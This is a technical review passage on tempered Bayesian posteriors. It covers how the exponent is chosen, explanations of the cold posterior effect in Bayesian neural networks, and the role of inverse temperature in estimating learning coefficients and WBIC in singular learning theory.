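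In the normal example with 100 observations, lowering η from 1 to 1/4 reduces the expected log-loss by 0.04, while a forecast with the right variance would reduce it by 0.81. With 10,000 observations, the same change in η reduces the loss by only 0.0004. An exponent of 1/300 gave good forecasts with 100 observations, but with 10,000 it would have to be about 1/30,000, which is below the range the theorem covers.

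In 2021, Wu and Martin suggested getting around this by tempering the forecast as well as the posterior. In this example, that turns each member N(w, 1) into N(w, 4), so the forecast has almost exactly the right variance. With the noisy and precise measurements, however, the same exponent would also give the precise measurement a variance of 4.

In small samples the exponent can matter even when the model is correct. McLatchie and colleagues show that a low exponent improves forecasts when the prior is already centred on the truth. They also warn that their theorem does not justify predicting from the maximum likelihood estimate alone. For example, if a coin that favours heads lands tails every time in a small sample, the estimated probability of heads is zero.

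### Learning the exponent from data

If forecasts barely depend on the exponent, their accuracy is a poor guide to choosing it. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated a regression and chose the exponent by leave-one-out cross-validation, which forecasts each observation from all the others. When the model was correct, the chosen exponent was effectively infinite for about half the data sets, and the remaining exponents shrank as the sample grew.

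When the model left out an important covariate, the chosen exponent shrank in proportion to 1/n. The model assumed a noise variance of 1, but omitting the covariate raised the actual variance to 2. With the prior used and two coefficients, the average forecast variance is about 1 + 2/(ηn + 1), which equals the actual variance of 2 when η = 1/n. At that exponent, the posterior carries about as much information as one observation, however large n is. The exponent selected by SafeBayes settled near a constant in both cases. On wage data from 28,155 men, cross-validation selected an infinite exponent for every model that Ray and colleagues tried, while SafeBayes selected values close to 1.

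Ray and colleagues also prove when such data-driven exponents are safe. If η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still becomes normal around the maximum likelihood estimate. For the posterior mean to be as accurate as that estimate, η must shrink more slowly than 1/√n, because the prior shifts the mean by an amount of order 1/(ηn), which must be small compared with the sampling error of order 1/√n. The inverse temperature 1/log n meets both conditions (for 10,000 observations it is about 0.11, compared with 0.0001 for 1/n and 0.01 for 1/√n), but the theorems assume a regular model. Meeting the conditions also does not restore coverage, because the posterior covariance is still J⁻¹/(ηn).

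Another way to choose the exponent is a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed selecting the smallest exponent that passes such a check. They draw parameters from the power posterior, simulate a data set from the untempered model for each draw, and compute its log-likelihood under that draw. An exponent passes if at least 10% of the simulated data sets have a lower log-likelihood than the real data do at the posterior mean.

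Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that a posterior predictive check cannot distinguish one exponent η from another in linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the posterior mean doesn't depend on η. The log-likelihood of a simulated data set under the parameters that generated it doesn't depend on η either, because it depends only on the simulated noise. The check therefore gives the same result for every exponent.

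Suppose the model is N(w, 1) and there are 100 observations. If the data come from N(0, 4), an exponent of 1/4 gives correct intervals, but every exponent fails the rule's test, including 1/4. If the data come from N(0, 1/4), an exponent of 4 gives correct intervals, but every exponent passes and the rule selects the smallest.

If the noise variance is unknown and has the standard reference prior, the result depends on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the data, so the analyst could work out the selected exponent before collecting any. In simulations with 80 observations and three coefficients, the rule always selected the smallest candidate, 0.1. The resulting 90% forecast intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those at η = 1.

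Le notes that this result does not apply to informative priors or other kinds of noise, and that it does not undermine the results Zafar and Nicholls obtained with a model of how word meanings change. The result also does not show that the data lack information about η. In the normal example, the residuals show that the true variance is 4, and the ratio J/K, estimated from the same data, gives 1/4.

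Lee and colleagues learn the exponent η from held-out data. They compute the power posterior on a training set, give η a prior, and update that prior using a separate calibration set. They score the calibration observations separately for forecasting and jointly for estimation. When the calibration set is large, joint scoring amounts to favouring exponents that give w* a high posterior density.

In the normal example with a flat prior, the best exponent for estimation is 1/(nȳ²), where ȳ is the training mean and the true mean is zero. With n = 100 training observations, it is 1/4 if ȳ is 0.2, but 1 if ȳ is 0.1 and 1/16 if ȳ is 0.4. The best exponent depends on the error in one particular training set. As a result, Lee and colleagues prove, their posterior for this exponent stays spread out however large the calibration set becomes. The best exponent for forecasting can be learned precisely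 under suitable conditions, but it is sometimes zero or infinite.

Lee and colleagues reply to McLatchie and colleagues that their results involve different limits. McLatchie and colleagues let the training set grow, which makes forecasts insensitive to η. Lee and colleagues keep the training set fixed and enlarge the calibration set, so even small differences between exponents eventually become measurable. This answers the claim that the exponent cannot be learned, though a measurable difference may still be too small to matter in practice.

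### Why the exponent mattered in the failing regressions

Grünwald and van Ommen found that a smaller exponent greatly improved predictions. This doesn't contradict the theorem that forecasts barely depend on the exponent, because the theorem assumes that the posterior concentrates around w* at every exponent considered. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, the posterior at η = 1 did not concentrate there until about 150 observations. After that the theorem can apply, and McLatchie and colleagues themselves note that the benefit of tempering fades as the sample grows.

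A sample size that is moderate for one model can therefore be small for another. In Grünwald and Langford's classification problem, more data does not remove the failure, and no sample is large enough for the theorem to apply.

McLatchie and colleagues also tested a wrong regression model and found that the exponent mattered little. Like Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, theirs has four coefficients of 0.1 and half the outcomes close to zero. But it has only five covariates, and the covariates for those outcomes are not also near zero, so the noise does not vary with the covariates in the same way. The model also fixes the noise variance at 1, about twice the actual average. A high fixed variance had removed the failure in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment when they averaged over regressions of different sizes. McLatchie and colleagues' experiment therefore supports the theorem where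 its assumptions hold, but does not test the failure that Grünwald and van Ommen found.

The measure of success matters too, because hypercompression gives anyone who chooses the exponent by log-loss little reason to lower it.

The theorem requires the posterior to concentrate around one best parameter. Tamano and Tomo's correction requires this too, along with positive definite curvature at that parameter. Because neural networks are singular models, they generally meet neither requirement. McLatchie and colleagues state that Bayesian neural networks never satisfy their assumptions, but suspect a similar result may hold under weaker ones.

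## Neural networks that predict better with exponents above one

The exponent η can greatly affect a neural network's predictions. Many networks predict better with η above 1, which sharpens the posterior, whereas SafeBayes searches downward from 1.

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, and researchers make predictions by drawing many sets of weights from the posterior and averaging their outputs. They call T = 1/η the temperature and describe a posterior with T below 1 as cold, so the improvement in predictions from exponents above one is known as the cold posterior effect. They usually raise the prior to the power 1/T along with the likelihood. With the usual normal prior, this only makes the prior narrower. For example, a cold posterior with exponent 100 is the same as the power posterior with exponent 100 and a prior one tenth as wide.

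### The 2020 experiments

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) studied two networks with a standard normal prior on every weight. ResNet-20 sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A CNN-LSTM, trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews, classified reviews as positive or negative. Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights by gradient descent with added noise, scaled so that the weights visited should follow the posterior.

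At η = 1, the image classifier labeled 88.2% of test images correctly. A single network trained in the usual way, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), reached 92.22%. Accuracy and log-loss both improved markedly at exponents above 10, and even at 10,000 the averaged predictions beat the single network. The review classifier labeled 81.95% of reviews correctly at η = 1 and did best at exponents between about 5 and 100.

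Wenzel and colleagues list eight earlier papers that used exponents above one without drawing attention to them, in some cases because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at η = 1. If the prior and likelihood were right and the sampling accurate, η = 1 should predict best on average, so at least one of the three had to be at fault.

### Inaccurate sampling

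Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. A sampler that adds too much noise spreads the weights too widely, and a higher exponent would compensate. Better predictions would then come from correcting a computational error, and wouldn't imply that the model is wrong.

Wenzel and colleagues found little sign that inaccurate sampling explains the advantage of exponents above 1. They fitted small networks to data generated from the networks' own prior, where η = 1 is best by construction. Their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method without the same bias, and both did best at η = 1. On CIFAR-10, exponents above 1 remained best for every batch size they tried. They also estimated that infinitely many samples would lower the log-loss at η = 1 from about 0.358 to 0.341, which is still higher than the loss with exponents above 1.

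Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, then ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-size networks, using all the data at every step. The effect was absent once they switched off data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. At η = 1 their networks outperformed ordinary training. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, confirmed that switching off augmentation also removes the effect with the sampler that needs less computation, so the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result is weaker evidence against that sampler than it first seemed.

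Cruder approximations to the posterior can still make exponents above 1 predict better. Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution in which all weights are independent. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that this can make predictions too uncertain, and that in the Gaussian cases it examines, a suitable exponent above 1 recovers the exact posterior's predictions. Suppose the inverse covariance matrix of two weights has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. The exact variance of their sum is 1.05, but the approximation gives 2, which an exponent of 1.9 corrects. The same exponent would worsen a prediction that depends on the difference between the weights, because the approximation already underestimates that variance as 2 instead of 20.

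### Labels with less noise than the likelihood assumes

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the benefit of exponents above one to a misspecified likelihood. The usual likelihood treats each label as one person's judgement, but the people who compiled CIFAR-10 and similar data sets left out ambiguous images. Suppose three people label every image independently, and an image enters the data set only if they all agree. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one labeller, the probability that all three choose "cat" is 0.9³, or 0.729. With S labellers, the likelihood should therefore be raised to the power S. A model that ignores the selection needs η above 1 because each recorded label stands for several. Raising the likelihood to a power is only an approximation, since a full analysis would also use the rejected images.

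In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020), Adlam, Snoek and Smith make a related argument, without modelling the labellers, that the usual priors imply far noisier labels than these data sets contain. In a simple two-class example, the chance that two labels for the same image would differ was 2% at η = 1 and about 0.4% at η = 100.

Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. On the images with the most agreement, raising the exponent cut the test error to about a third. On randomly chosen images, it cut the error by only about 20%. When Aitchison added random errors to CIFAR-10 labels, the effect shrank and eventually reversed. The effect also almost vanished when the network learned from about 50 separate labels per image instead of one. This last result is weaker evidence for the theory, because 50 labels make the likelihood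 about 50 times as strong, which is nearly what raising the exponent does.

Noci and colleagues found that, without augmentation, η = 1 was close to the best exponent on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, although both sets are curated. They then simulated strict curation, using trained networks as the labellers, and the effect appeared only when they curated the test images too. This makes sense if the gain comes from more confident predictions. When three labellers each independently say "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" otherwise, 99.9% of unanimous verdicts are "cat", so a forecast of 90% is too cautious. Curation can therefore produce the effect, but it does not account for the original result on CIFAR-10.

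### Augmented images

Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and shifted the CIFAR-10 images during training. The usual procedure averages the log-probability of the label over the altered versions of each image, so K versions count as one observation. If they were K independent observations, the right exponent on this average would be K. They are far from independent, but they may still carry more information than a single image, in which case the exponent should be above 1.

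The average is also not a proper likelihood, because the resulting class probabilities need not sum to 1. If a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for one augmented version of an image and 0.5 for another, averaging the logarithms yields 0.70 for "cat" and 0.07 for the other class. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) argues that augmentation makes the model underconfident about its labels and that tempering corrects this. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) likewise treats augmentation as a source of misspecification and shows that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct for it.

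Experiments strongly support data augmentation as a cause of the cold posterior effect. Noci and colleagues produced the effect on both SVHN and CIFAR-10 just by turning augmentation on. But the improper likelihood that augmentation creates cannot be the whole cause, because the effect persisted when Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues constructed valid likelihoods for augmented images in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021). Augmentation also does not explain the effect on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues used none.

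### Priors that favour bad functions

When Wenzel and colleagues drew image classifiers from their prior, each one assigned almost all images to the same few classes. Making the prior wider or narrower did not remove the cold posterior effect, and in a separate experiment deeper and wider networks needed higher exponents. The prior can remain influential because these networks can have at least as many weights as observations.

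Noci and colleagues tested this by training on random subsets of SVHN, without augmentation. Exponents above one improved predictions on the subsets, though they had not on the full data set, and the improvement was larger with 4,096 images than with 32,768. Random subsets are as curated as the full data set, so Aitchison's theory predicts the same best exponent at every size, whereas a bad prior should do more harm with less data.

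Sharpening can help even though it strengthens the prior along with the likelihood, because the probability of a set of weights depends on its volume as well as its density. Suppose good weights have 100 times the posterior density of mediocre ones, but the mediocre ones fill 1,000 times the volume. At η = 1, the mediocre weights hold ten times as much probability. Raising η to 2 squares the density ratio to 10,000, so the good weights then hold ten times as much.

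This explanation does not require misspecification. In a small experiment by Noci and colleagues, the network could represent the best boundary between two classes, a straight line, yet exponents above 1 still predicted better. The sharpened posterior seemed to give simpler boundaries. Noci and colleagues suggest that Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions needed a lower exponent because their prior favoured simple functions, while network priors favour overcomplicated ones. De Heide and colleagues' regressions fit this suggestion, since exponents above 1 worked best when the true coefficients were far from the prior mean.

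Changing the prior has had mixed results in removing the advantage of exponents above one. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) describes a large comparison by Vincent Fortuin and colleagues in which heavy-tailed priors made η = 1 the best exponent for accuracy and log-loss. But those posteriors tended to predict worse than cold posteriors with normal priors. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that priors chosen using data seem to weaken this advantage in small networks and strengthen it in large ones.

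Recent work has not settled the matter. *Priors Matter* (2025) also reports the effect in networks that learn to play simplified Atari games, where higher exponents were associated with better play. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference methods.

### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, argues that the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, and that a wrong model or prior produces it only by causing underfitting. Ng and colleagues adapt the argument to posteriors that also temper the prior. If updating the posterior on one extra observation from the true distribution would, on average, lower its loss on the existing training data, then the posterior was giving those data too little weight, and a slightly higher exponent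 improves the expected log-loss on new data. If the update would raise the average training loss, a slightly lower exponent is better.

Underfitting in this sense is nearly the same thing as benefiting from a higher exponent, so it is more a diagnosis than a separate cause. It does distinguish two kinds of wrong model. With the model N(w, 1), for example, raising η improves forecasts slightly when the truth is N(0, 1/4), while lowering it improves them when the truth is N(0, 4).

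### Estimating the exponent

Researchers usually find the best temperature by trying several, which requires sampling a new posterior for each. Ng and colleagues estimate it before sampling. They raise the network's predicted probabilities to the power η, rescale them to add up to 1, and use SGD to find the weights and η that maximize the likelihood of the training labels. They keep the values that do best on a separate validation set and sample the posterior once, using that η. In regression with a fixed noise variance σ², the tempered model has variance σ²/η, so estimating η is equivalent to estimating the noise variance.

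For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, finding the exponent took 35 minutes and sampling took another 327. A search over ten temperatures would have taken 3,270 minutes.

| Task | SGD | η = 1 | Estimated η | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation, accuracy | 91.9% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 without augmentation, accuracy | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 99.05% | 99.28% | 99.38% | 99.32% |
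| Concrete strength, squared error × 1,000 | 106 | 75 | 82 | 76 |
| Building energy use, squared error × 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Naval engines, squared error × 1,000 | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.027 |

The large gain came with augmented images, where the estimated exponent averaged about 13. There was a small gain without augmentation, contrary to Izmailov and colleagues' result, but the estimates varied so much between runs that their average of about 10 is unreliable. For predicting concrete strength, η = 1 did as well as any other value.

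Theory cannot yet supply the exponent. Ng and colleagues cite a large-sample formula from singular learning theory, which covers wrong models as well as networks:

expected log-loss ≈ log-loss of the KL-optimal distribution + [(λ − ν)/η + ν]/n

Here λ is the learning coefficient, and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. In a correct regular model with d parameters, both equal d/2, so η cancels. In a network, ν depends on η, but nobody has worked out how. The prior's influence also disappears from the formula, so it could not describe the effect of a bad prior in a finite sample.

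### Why the advice differs

Ng and colleagues trace the conflicting advice to different aims. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning train large networks on big, nearly noiseless data sets and mostly judge them by log-loss on new data. Statisticians who study generalized posteriors work with smaller, noisier data sets and regular models, and want calibrated intervals or a posterior that concentrates on the KL-optimal distribution. Such concentration can worsen the log-loss, as in the hypercompression example.

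This explains only part of the disagreement, because Grünwald and van Ommen also wanted good predictions, measured by squared error, and got them by lowering η. Results on calibration are mixed too. Wenzel and colleagues found that cold posteriors improved the calibration of predicted probabilities, whereas Fortuin and colleagues found that lower exponents tended to do better on the same measure.

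Misspecification alone does not determine whether the best exponent is above or below 1, even when the aim is fixed. Adlam and colleagues showed this in a regression where they could compute every posterior exactly. They generated 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them with the correct prior over functions, tempering both the posterior and the noise in the forecasts. With the noise level set correctly, the log-loss on new data was lowest at η = 1. The best exponent was above 1 when they assumed a noise level ten times too high and below 1 when they assumed one ten times too low.

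## The case that inverse temperature is only a measuring device for complexity

Statisticians and Bayesian deep learning researchers temper a posterior to use it for predictions, intervals or beliefs. Singular learning theorists sample a tempered posterior only to measure its average loss, from which they estimate the free energy or the learning coefficient λ. If the inverse temperature β has no other purpose, it only has to make these estimates accurate and does not have to correct for a wrong model.

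Both quantities are hard to obtain directly. The free energy is an integral over every parameter of the model, and the λ of a singular model depends on the unknown true distribution. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) showed how to estimate them from the average loss at one or two inverse temperatures.

### From volume to average loss

Let L(w) be the average log-loss of w on the n observations, and L₀ its value at the KL-optimal parameter. The share of the prior on parameters whose excess loss is below ε shrinks like ε^λ, so the prior density of the excess loss e is proportional to e^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβe):

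density of e ∝ e^(λ−1) · exp(−nβe)

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Summed over the n observations, the average loss under the tempered posterior is therefore about

nL₀ + λ/β

Lowering β lets the parameters move to higher losses, and λ is the rate at which the total loss rises with 1/β. This sketch ignores the random difference between the sample loss and the expected loss, which Watanabe's proof has to control.

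The free energy leads to the same formula. With exponent β it is

F(β) = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−nβL(w)) dw ≈ nβL₀ + λ log(nβ)

Differentiating the integral with respect to β gives exactly the average of nL(w) under the tempered posterior, and differentiating the approximation gives nL₀ + λ/β. At β = 1/log n, the latter becomes nL₀ + λ log n, which is the approximation to the ordinary free energy F(1). Watanabe calls this average at β = 1/log n the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. For a regular model, it agrees in large samples with the older Bayesian information criterion, whose complexity penalty is half the parameter count times log n.

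### One temperature in place of many

The derivative also gives an exact formula. F(0) is zero because the prior integrates to 1, so

F(1) = ∫₀¹ (average total log-loss at inverse temperature β) dβ

Statisticians call this thermodynamic integration. It uses no large-sample approximation and does not require the model to be correct. In practice, one samples power posteriors at a series of exponents between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. Watanabe notes that an accurate answer takes a huge amount of computation.

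WBIC replaces the area under this curve with the curve's height at a single β. The average loss falls as β rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the total loss, so the height equals the area at exactly one β between 0 and 1. Watanabe proves this for any loss that varies across parameters, and also proves that the ratio of this β to 1/log n tends to 1 as the sample size n grows.

The logarithm comes from integrating the curve, whose height above nL₀ is λ/β until β falls to about 1/n, where the prior begins to dominate. The area under λ/β between β = 1/n and β = 1 is λ log n, which is also the value of λ/β at β = 1/log n.

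In a finite sample, the matching value also depends on the data and the prior. Take the model N(w, 1) again, with a normal prior of variance v whose mean happens to equal the sample mean. The matching value is then

1/log(1 + nv) − 1/(nv)

With 100 observations and v = 1, this is 0.207, close to 1/log 100 = 0.217. With v = 100 it is only 0.108, and WBIC underestimates the free energy by 2.3. This error is a constant that depends on the prior, so it shrinks relative to λ log n as n grows, but with 100 observations λ log n is also only 2.3. The error hardly affects the measurement of λ. With the broad prior and β = 0.217, β times the average excess loss is 0.4998, and the true value of λ is 1/2.

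Convergence can be slow even for λ. In general, WBIC has a random error of order √(log n), so the error in an estimate of λ shrinks only like 1/√(log n). Halving that error would require quadrupling log n, for example by increasing the sample from 10⁶ observations to 10²⁴. Watanabe shows that this error term vanishes in some models, including regular ones.

### Estimating λ without knowing the best parameter

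To extract λ from the average loss, one has to remove nL₀, which is unknown. Watanabe does so by subtracting the averages at two inverse temperatures:

λ ≈ (average total loss at β₁ − average total loss at β₂) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

Watanabe tested this on reduced-rank regression, which predicts six outputs from six inputs through a product of two matrices. The size of the matrices limits the rank of the product, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it can represent. The true product had rank 3, and Watanabe used 100 data sets of 500 observations each. Watanabe sampled at β = 1/log n and reweighted the same samples to get the average at β = 1.5/log n.

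| Maximum rank in the model | Half the parameter count | True λ | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

The standard deviation across data sets rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.88 for the largest. In the largest model, half the parameter count is more than twice the true λ. The first two models are misspecified because they cannot represent a product of rank 3. The estimates were also accurate for these models, although Watanabe's theorems cover only some kinds of misspecification. WBIC was lowest at the correct rank in all 100 data sets.

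### A local estimate for one trained network

Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is impractical, and the local learning coefficient does not require it. Lau and colleagues therefore keep the samples close to the trained parameters w*. They sample from

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²), rescaled to total 1

where γ sets the strength of a tether that pulls w back towards w*. Their estimate of the local learning coefficient is

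nβ · [average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)]

with β = 1/log n. The trained network supplies the baseline, so one temperature is enough. The estimate is low if perturbing the weights barely raises the loss.

They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which costs about as much per step as ordinary training:

1. Start at w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-loss on a small random batch of data and multiply it by nβ.
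3. Move a small step against this gradient, with an added pull of strength γ towards w*.
4. Add normal noise whose variance equals the step size.
5. Record the loss on the batch and repeat, discarding the early steps, before the loss has levelled off.

With a million observations, β = 1/log n is 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000. Despite the small exponent, the posterior is still about as concentrated as 72,000 observations at full weight would make it.

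The model N(w, 1) provides a check. With a flat prior and no tether, the posterior is normal around the sample mean ȳ with variance 1/(nβ). The total excess loss is n(w − ȳ)²/2, and its posterior mean is 1/(2β). Multiplying by β gives 1/2, the correct λ, for every β, sample size and true variance. When the truth was N(0, 4), accurate intervals required a β of 1/4 and the best forecasts from 100 observations required about 1/300, but any β works for measuring λ. This is the clearest support for treating β as part of the measurement rather than as a repair for a wrong model.

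### Tests on networks with a known answer

The true learning coefficient λ is known for few networks. The largest are deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. They compute only linear functions, but they are singular because many combinations of weights give the same function. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their λ in 2024.

Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula on more than 500 random networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. They used 100,000 observations for the smaller networks and a million for the larger ones. The estimates were close to the true values across the whole range, whether the researchers started from the parameters that generated the data or first trained the network to find a minimum.

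This is good evidence that noisy gradient steps can measure λ at a realistic size, but the conditions were favourable. The data came from a network in the model, with almost no noise. The formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the global minima, but the estimates came from one minimum. Lau and colleagues expect the difference to be small. They also chose the step size and the number of steps separately for each range of network sizes. They have not proved their conjecture that, under suitable conditions on γ, the tethered posterior has the same coefficient as the region around w*.

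For ordinary networks, there is no formula to check the estimates against. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower complexity estimates and higher test accuracy. They kept the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison and interpreted only the differences between the networks' estimates.

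If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, the loss has not finished rising and the estimate of λ is too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate. If the sampler finds a region with lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for λ. Lau and colleagues removed such cases from the ResNet18 results by hand and report that they were rare.

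### The bias at a finite temperature

Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified a constant error in WBIC. Relative to nL₀ + λ log n, WBIC is on average too low by the singular fluctuation ν, which also appears in the formula for a network's expected log-loss. (The title refers to overestimating the marginal likelihood, which means underestimating the free energy.) To estimate ν from the same samples, one computes the variance of each observation's log-loss across the posterior, adds these variances, and multiplies by β/2.

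Imai tested the correction on two regressions whose exact free energy is known. They predict the strength of 42 pieces of pine from different density measurements.

| | First regression | Second regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact free energy | 310.1 | 301.7 | 8.4 |
| WBIC | 308.1 | 299.3 | 8.8 |
| WBIC with correction | 310.1 | 300.8 | 9.3 |

Each regression has three parameters, so λ log n is 5.6, and the errors of 2.0 and 2.4 are large by comparison. The correction brought both values closer to the truth. However, choosing between the regressions requires only the difference between the two values, and the correction made that difference slightly less accurate because the original errors had mostly cancelled.

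The same bias affects the estimate of λ if the baseline is L₀, the loss of the KL-optimal parameter. The estimate then averages λ − βν. In the model N(w, 1), ν is half the true variance. If the data come from N(0, 1), the average estimate with 100 observations is 0.39 instead of the correct 0.5. If they come from N(0, 4), it is 0.07, and even a million observations raise it only to 0.36. A smaller β reduces this bias.

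Using the best-fitting parameter ȳ as the baseline removes the bias, as in the earlier check. This favours Lau and colleagues' practice of using the trained parameters. But Watanabe warns against this substitution in singular models, because the best-fitting parameter can follow the noise in the sample much more closely than it does in regular models. Its loss is then far below nL₀, which pushes the estimate up. Lau and colleagues looked for a harmful effect in deep linear networks and found none, but their data contained almost no noise to fit.

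### Estimators that try to avoid choosing β

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, criticize Watanabe's two-temperature method because its accuracy is highly sensitive to the choice of β values, for which there is no established rule. They also describe an estimator by Imai that uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. The total excess loss is approximately gamma-distributed with variance λ/β², so β² times the variance estimates λ. This estimator needs only one temperature and no baseline, and in the model N(w, 1) it gives 1/2 at every β. Takio and Suzuki found it unstable from one run to the next.

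They propose a different baseline:

λ ≈ (WBIC − total log-loss of the ordinary Bayesian forecasts on the sample) / log n

The forecasts come from the posterior at β = 1, so one has to sample that posterior as well. Takio and Suzuki ran simulations with a normal model and a mixture of two Poisson distributions, both of which contained the true distribution, and report lower bias and variance than with either earlier method.

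This estimator can be inaccurate when the model is wrong. For N(w, 1) with a flat prior and a truth of N(0, 4), it gives about 1/2 + 1.5/log n. The error term shrinks slowly, so the estimate is 0.83 for 100 observations and still 0.61 for a million. The error arises because the baseline comes from the posterior at β = 1. Averaging over that posterior makes the forecasts slightly wider than any member of the model, and because the data are more spread out than the model assumes, these forecasts fit the sample better than the best single parameter does. This is a mild form of the mixing that causes hypercompression.

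### β and the scale of the measurement

In theory, the choice of β matters less as the sample grows. But λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, and an experiment has a finite tolerance of about 1/(nβ). If the loss has a different shape at different scales, the estimate depends on which scale the experiment reaches.

Suppose a single parameter has excess loss 0.001w² + w⁴. Very close to zero the first term dominates and λ is 1/2. Further out the second term dominates, and the loss looks like w⁴, for which λ is 1/4. Computing Lau and colleagues' estimate for this loss, without a tether, gives

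| nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 72,000 | 0.29 |
| 10 billion | 0.50 |

With a million observations and the standard β, a perfect sampler would give an estimate of 0.29 for a parameter whose λ is 1/2. This need not be a defect, since a researcher may care more about how the loss behaves at the scale a million observations can resolve than in an unreachable limit. But the estimate then describes the loss at that scale, so its meaning depends on nβ.

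The tether has a related effect. In a direction where the excess loss is hw²/2, the estimate is

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

A direction counts fully if its curvature h is far above γ/(nβ) and hardly at all if h is far below it. At γ = 1 and nβ = 72,000, this threshold is about 0.000014. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, but h can change relative to the threshold. Measuring a weight in units ten times as large multiplies h by 100, which can move a direction from below the threshold to above it.

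Some researchers vary β to see how the posterior changes. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, uses the fact that the average of any quantity over the tempered posterior changes with β at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the log-likelihood. A sharp change must therefore come with large fluctuations. In a network with ten hidden units, the effective number of active units fell as β rose. It fluctuated most at intermediate β, where the posterior included networks with different numbers of active units. Plummer found similar peaks in a mixture model and in reduced-rank regression, and treats WBIC as a measurement at one point on such a curve. Measurements on opposite sides of a peak would describe different kinds of network, so a single β can miss a change that a sweep would reveal. However, a sweep takes much more computation than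 a single measurement. Plummer also describes the experiments as illustrative.

The corrections can also change with β. In the model N(w, 1), the singular fluctuation ν is nearly the same at every β in large samples. But *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026) found that in a mixture of two normal distributions with 200 observations, the estimated ν fell smoothly as β rose from 0.25 to 2. A correction computed from the ordinary posterior may therefore be wrong for a measurement at β = 1/log n.

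### A configuration that did not transfer

Some researchers calibrate β along with the sampler's other settings instead of fixing it at 1/log n. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) did this for transformers trained on modular arithmetic. For one network, the estimate was 116.7 ± 2.2 after a search over 25 combinations of settings, compared with 157 ± 57 under a configuration fixed in advance.

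The gap between 117 and 157 does not cleanly measure the error, because Shirodkar labels the second result as coming from a network with a different activation function. Shirodkar also checked whether separate runs of the sampler agreed, using a statistic that is near 1 when they do and accepting values up to 1.1. The statistic was 0.99 after calibration but 1.30 for the locked configuration, so those runs disagreed too much for 157 to be a usable estimate. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of β, because the step size and the tether matter as well.

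Calibration did not always help. Shirodkar tuned the step size and the tether for each of 18 saved networks, and seven still gave either a negative estimate or runs that disagreed. Even when runs agree, the estimate may be inaccurate. For the network with the estimate of 116.7, restricting the sampler to the weights of a single block gave 147 ± 2. If the loss were quadratic and the settings the same, the estimate for one block could not exceed the estimate for the whole network. The small error bars show that the runs agreed with each other, but either the settings differed between the two estimates or the loss is far from quadratic.

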